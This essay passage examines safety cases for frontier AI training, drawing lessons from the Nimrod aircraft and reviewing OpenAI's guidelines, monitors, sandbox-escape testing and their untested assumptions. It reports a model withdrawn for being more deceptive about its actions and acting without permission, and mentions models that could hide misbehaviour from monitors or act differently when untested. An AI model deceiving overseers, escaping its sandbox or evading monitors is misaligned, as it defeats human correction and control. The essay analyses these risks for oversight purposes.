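The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has proposed a definition of a safety case for AI that is almost identical to the defence standard's. It requires a "comprehensible" argument, where the standard as Haddon-Cave quotes it has "comprehensive". After the Nimrod, "comprehensible" seems to me the better requirement.

Anthropic adopted the definition in 2024 for what it called sketches of safety cases. It thought it was probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system would be safe in the real world. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally ending in an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying the system causes a catastrophe. It expected a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages, the kind of length Haddon-Cave complained about.

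*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as nascent. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol has the main parts of a small safety case: a claim about what the model could not do, evidence for that claim, and METR's doubts about its own measurements.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

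Several of the guidelines resemble the remedies proposed after the Nimrod. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that a second employee must write a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

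OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also describes some of the tests, which support different parts of the safety argument to different degrees.

| What has to be true | What OpenAI tests | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
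| A model in training cannot reach the internet | Teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment | The model in training is no better at escaping than the models used in the test |
| Monitors notice misaligned actions | How reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions | The model does not learn to hide misbehaviour, and new kinds of it resemble the known ones |
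| The model stays within its instructions | Its behaviour in evaluations, some of them based on real incidents | It behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test |

The claim about the internet has the most direct support, because OpenAI owns the training environment and can attack the actual system the claim is about. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend attacking it with snapshots of the model in training. These attackers are close to the model in ability, although the model may keep improving after each snapshot.

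The same article points out that the guidelines don't cover deployment, inside or outside the company. A safety case for a training run therefore doesn't show that the finished model is safe for customers.

OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm. As with two versions of a program, we can't simply multiply the layers' failure probabilities to get the probability that they all fail, because the failures may not be independent. A model capable enough to find a hole in its sandbox may also be better at making its actions look innocent to a monitor, so both layers could fail together.

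Such an argument can fail quickly once a system is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier in the year, during limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and improved the model. It says better results on these evaluations then led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is the company's own account, but evidence of this kind links a test to the deployed system, and most of the other assumptions in the table lack it.

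### Whether the evidence is good enough

Critics can argue that the evidence needed for an AI safety case doesn't exist yet. The engineers of a reactor shutdown system can use failure records for its parts, a specification that says what counts as a failure, and software simple enough to analyse. AI developers have little of this. To show that a training run has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, they would have to be more than 99.99 percent sure of their argument, unless they could show that a mistake in it would probably be harmless. They would also be assuming that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test, and the evidence on that is mixed. A long document that hides this weakness could do harm by reassuring people, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft did.

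Defenders of safety cases reply that developers will train these models anyway, and that writing a safety case at least forces them to record what they don't know. Developers can then see what to measure next, and dissenters have something specific to challenge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes roughly this view of OpenAI's guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He doubts the guidelines would be enough, but thinks carrying them out fully would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

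The critics are right that nobody can currently support a figure like 1 in 10,000 for such a run. The reply is still a good reason to write safety cases, provided a gap can stop the work. The fire hazard on the Nimrod was recorded as an open question, but the aircraft kept flying. OpenAI's vetoes and pauses are meant to prevent this, but the people who hold the vetoes also run a company that wants to release models.

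There is some evidence that OpenAI will act on bad results. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal* interview that Mowshowitz quotes, the model was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. But it is harder to stop a training run when every test so far has gone well and the only objection is that nobody has checked an assumption.
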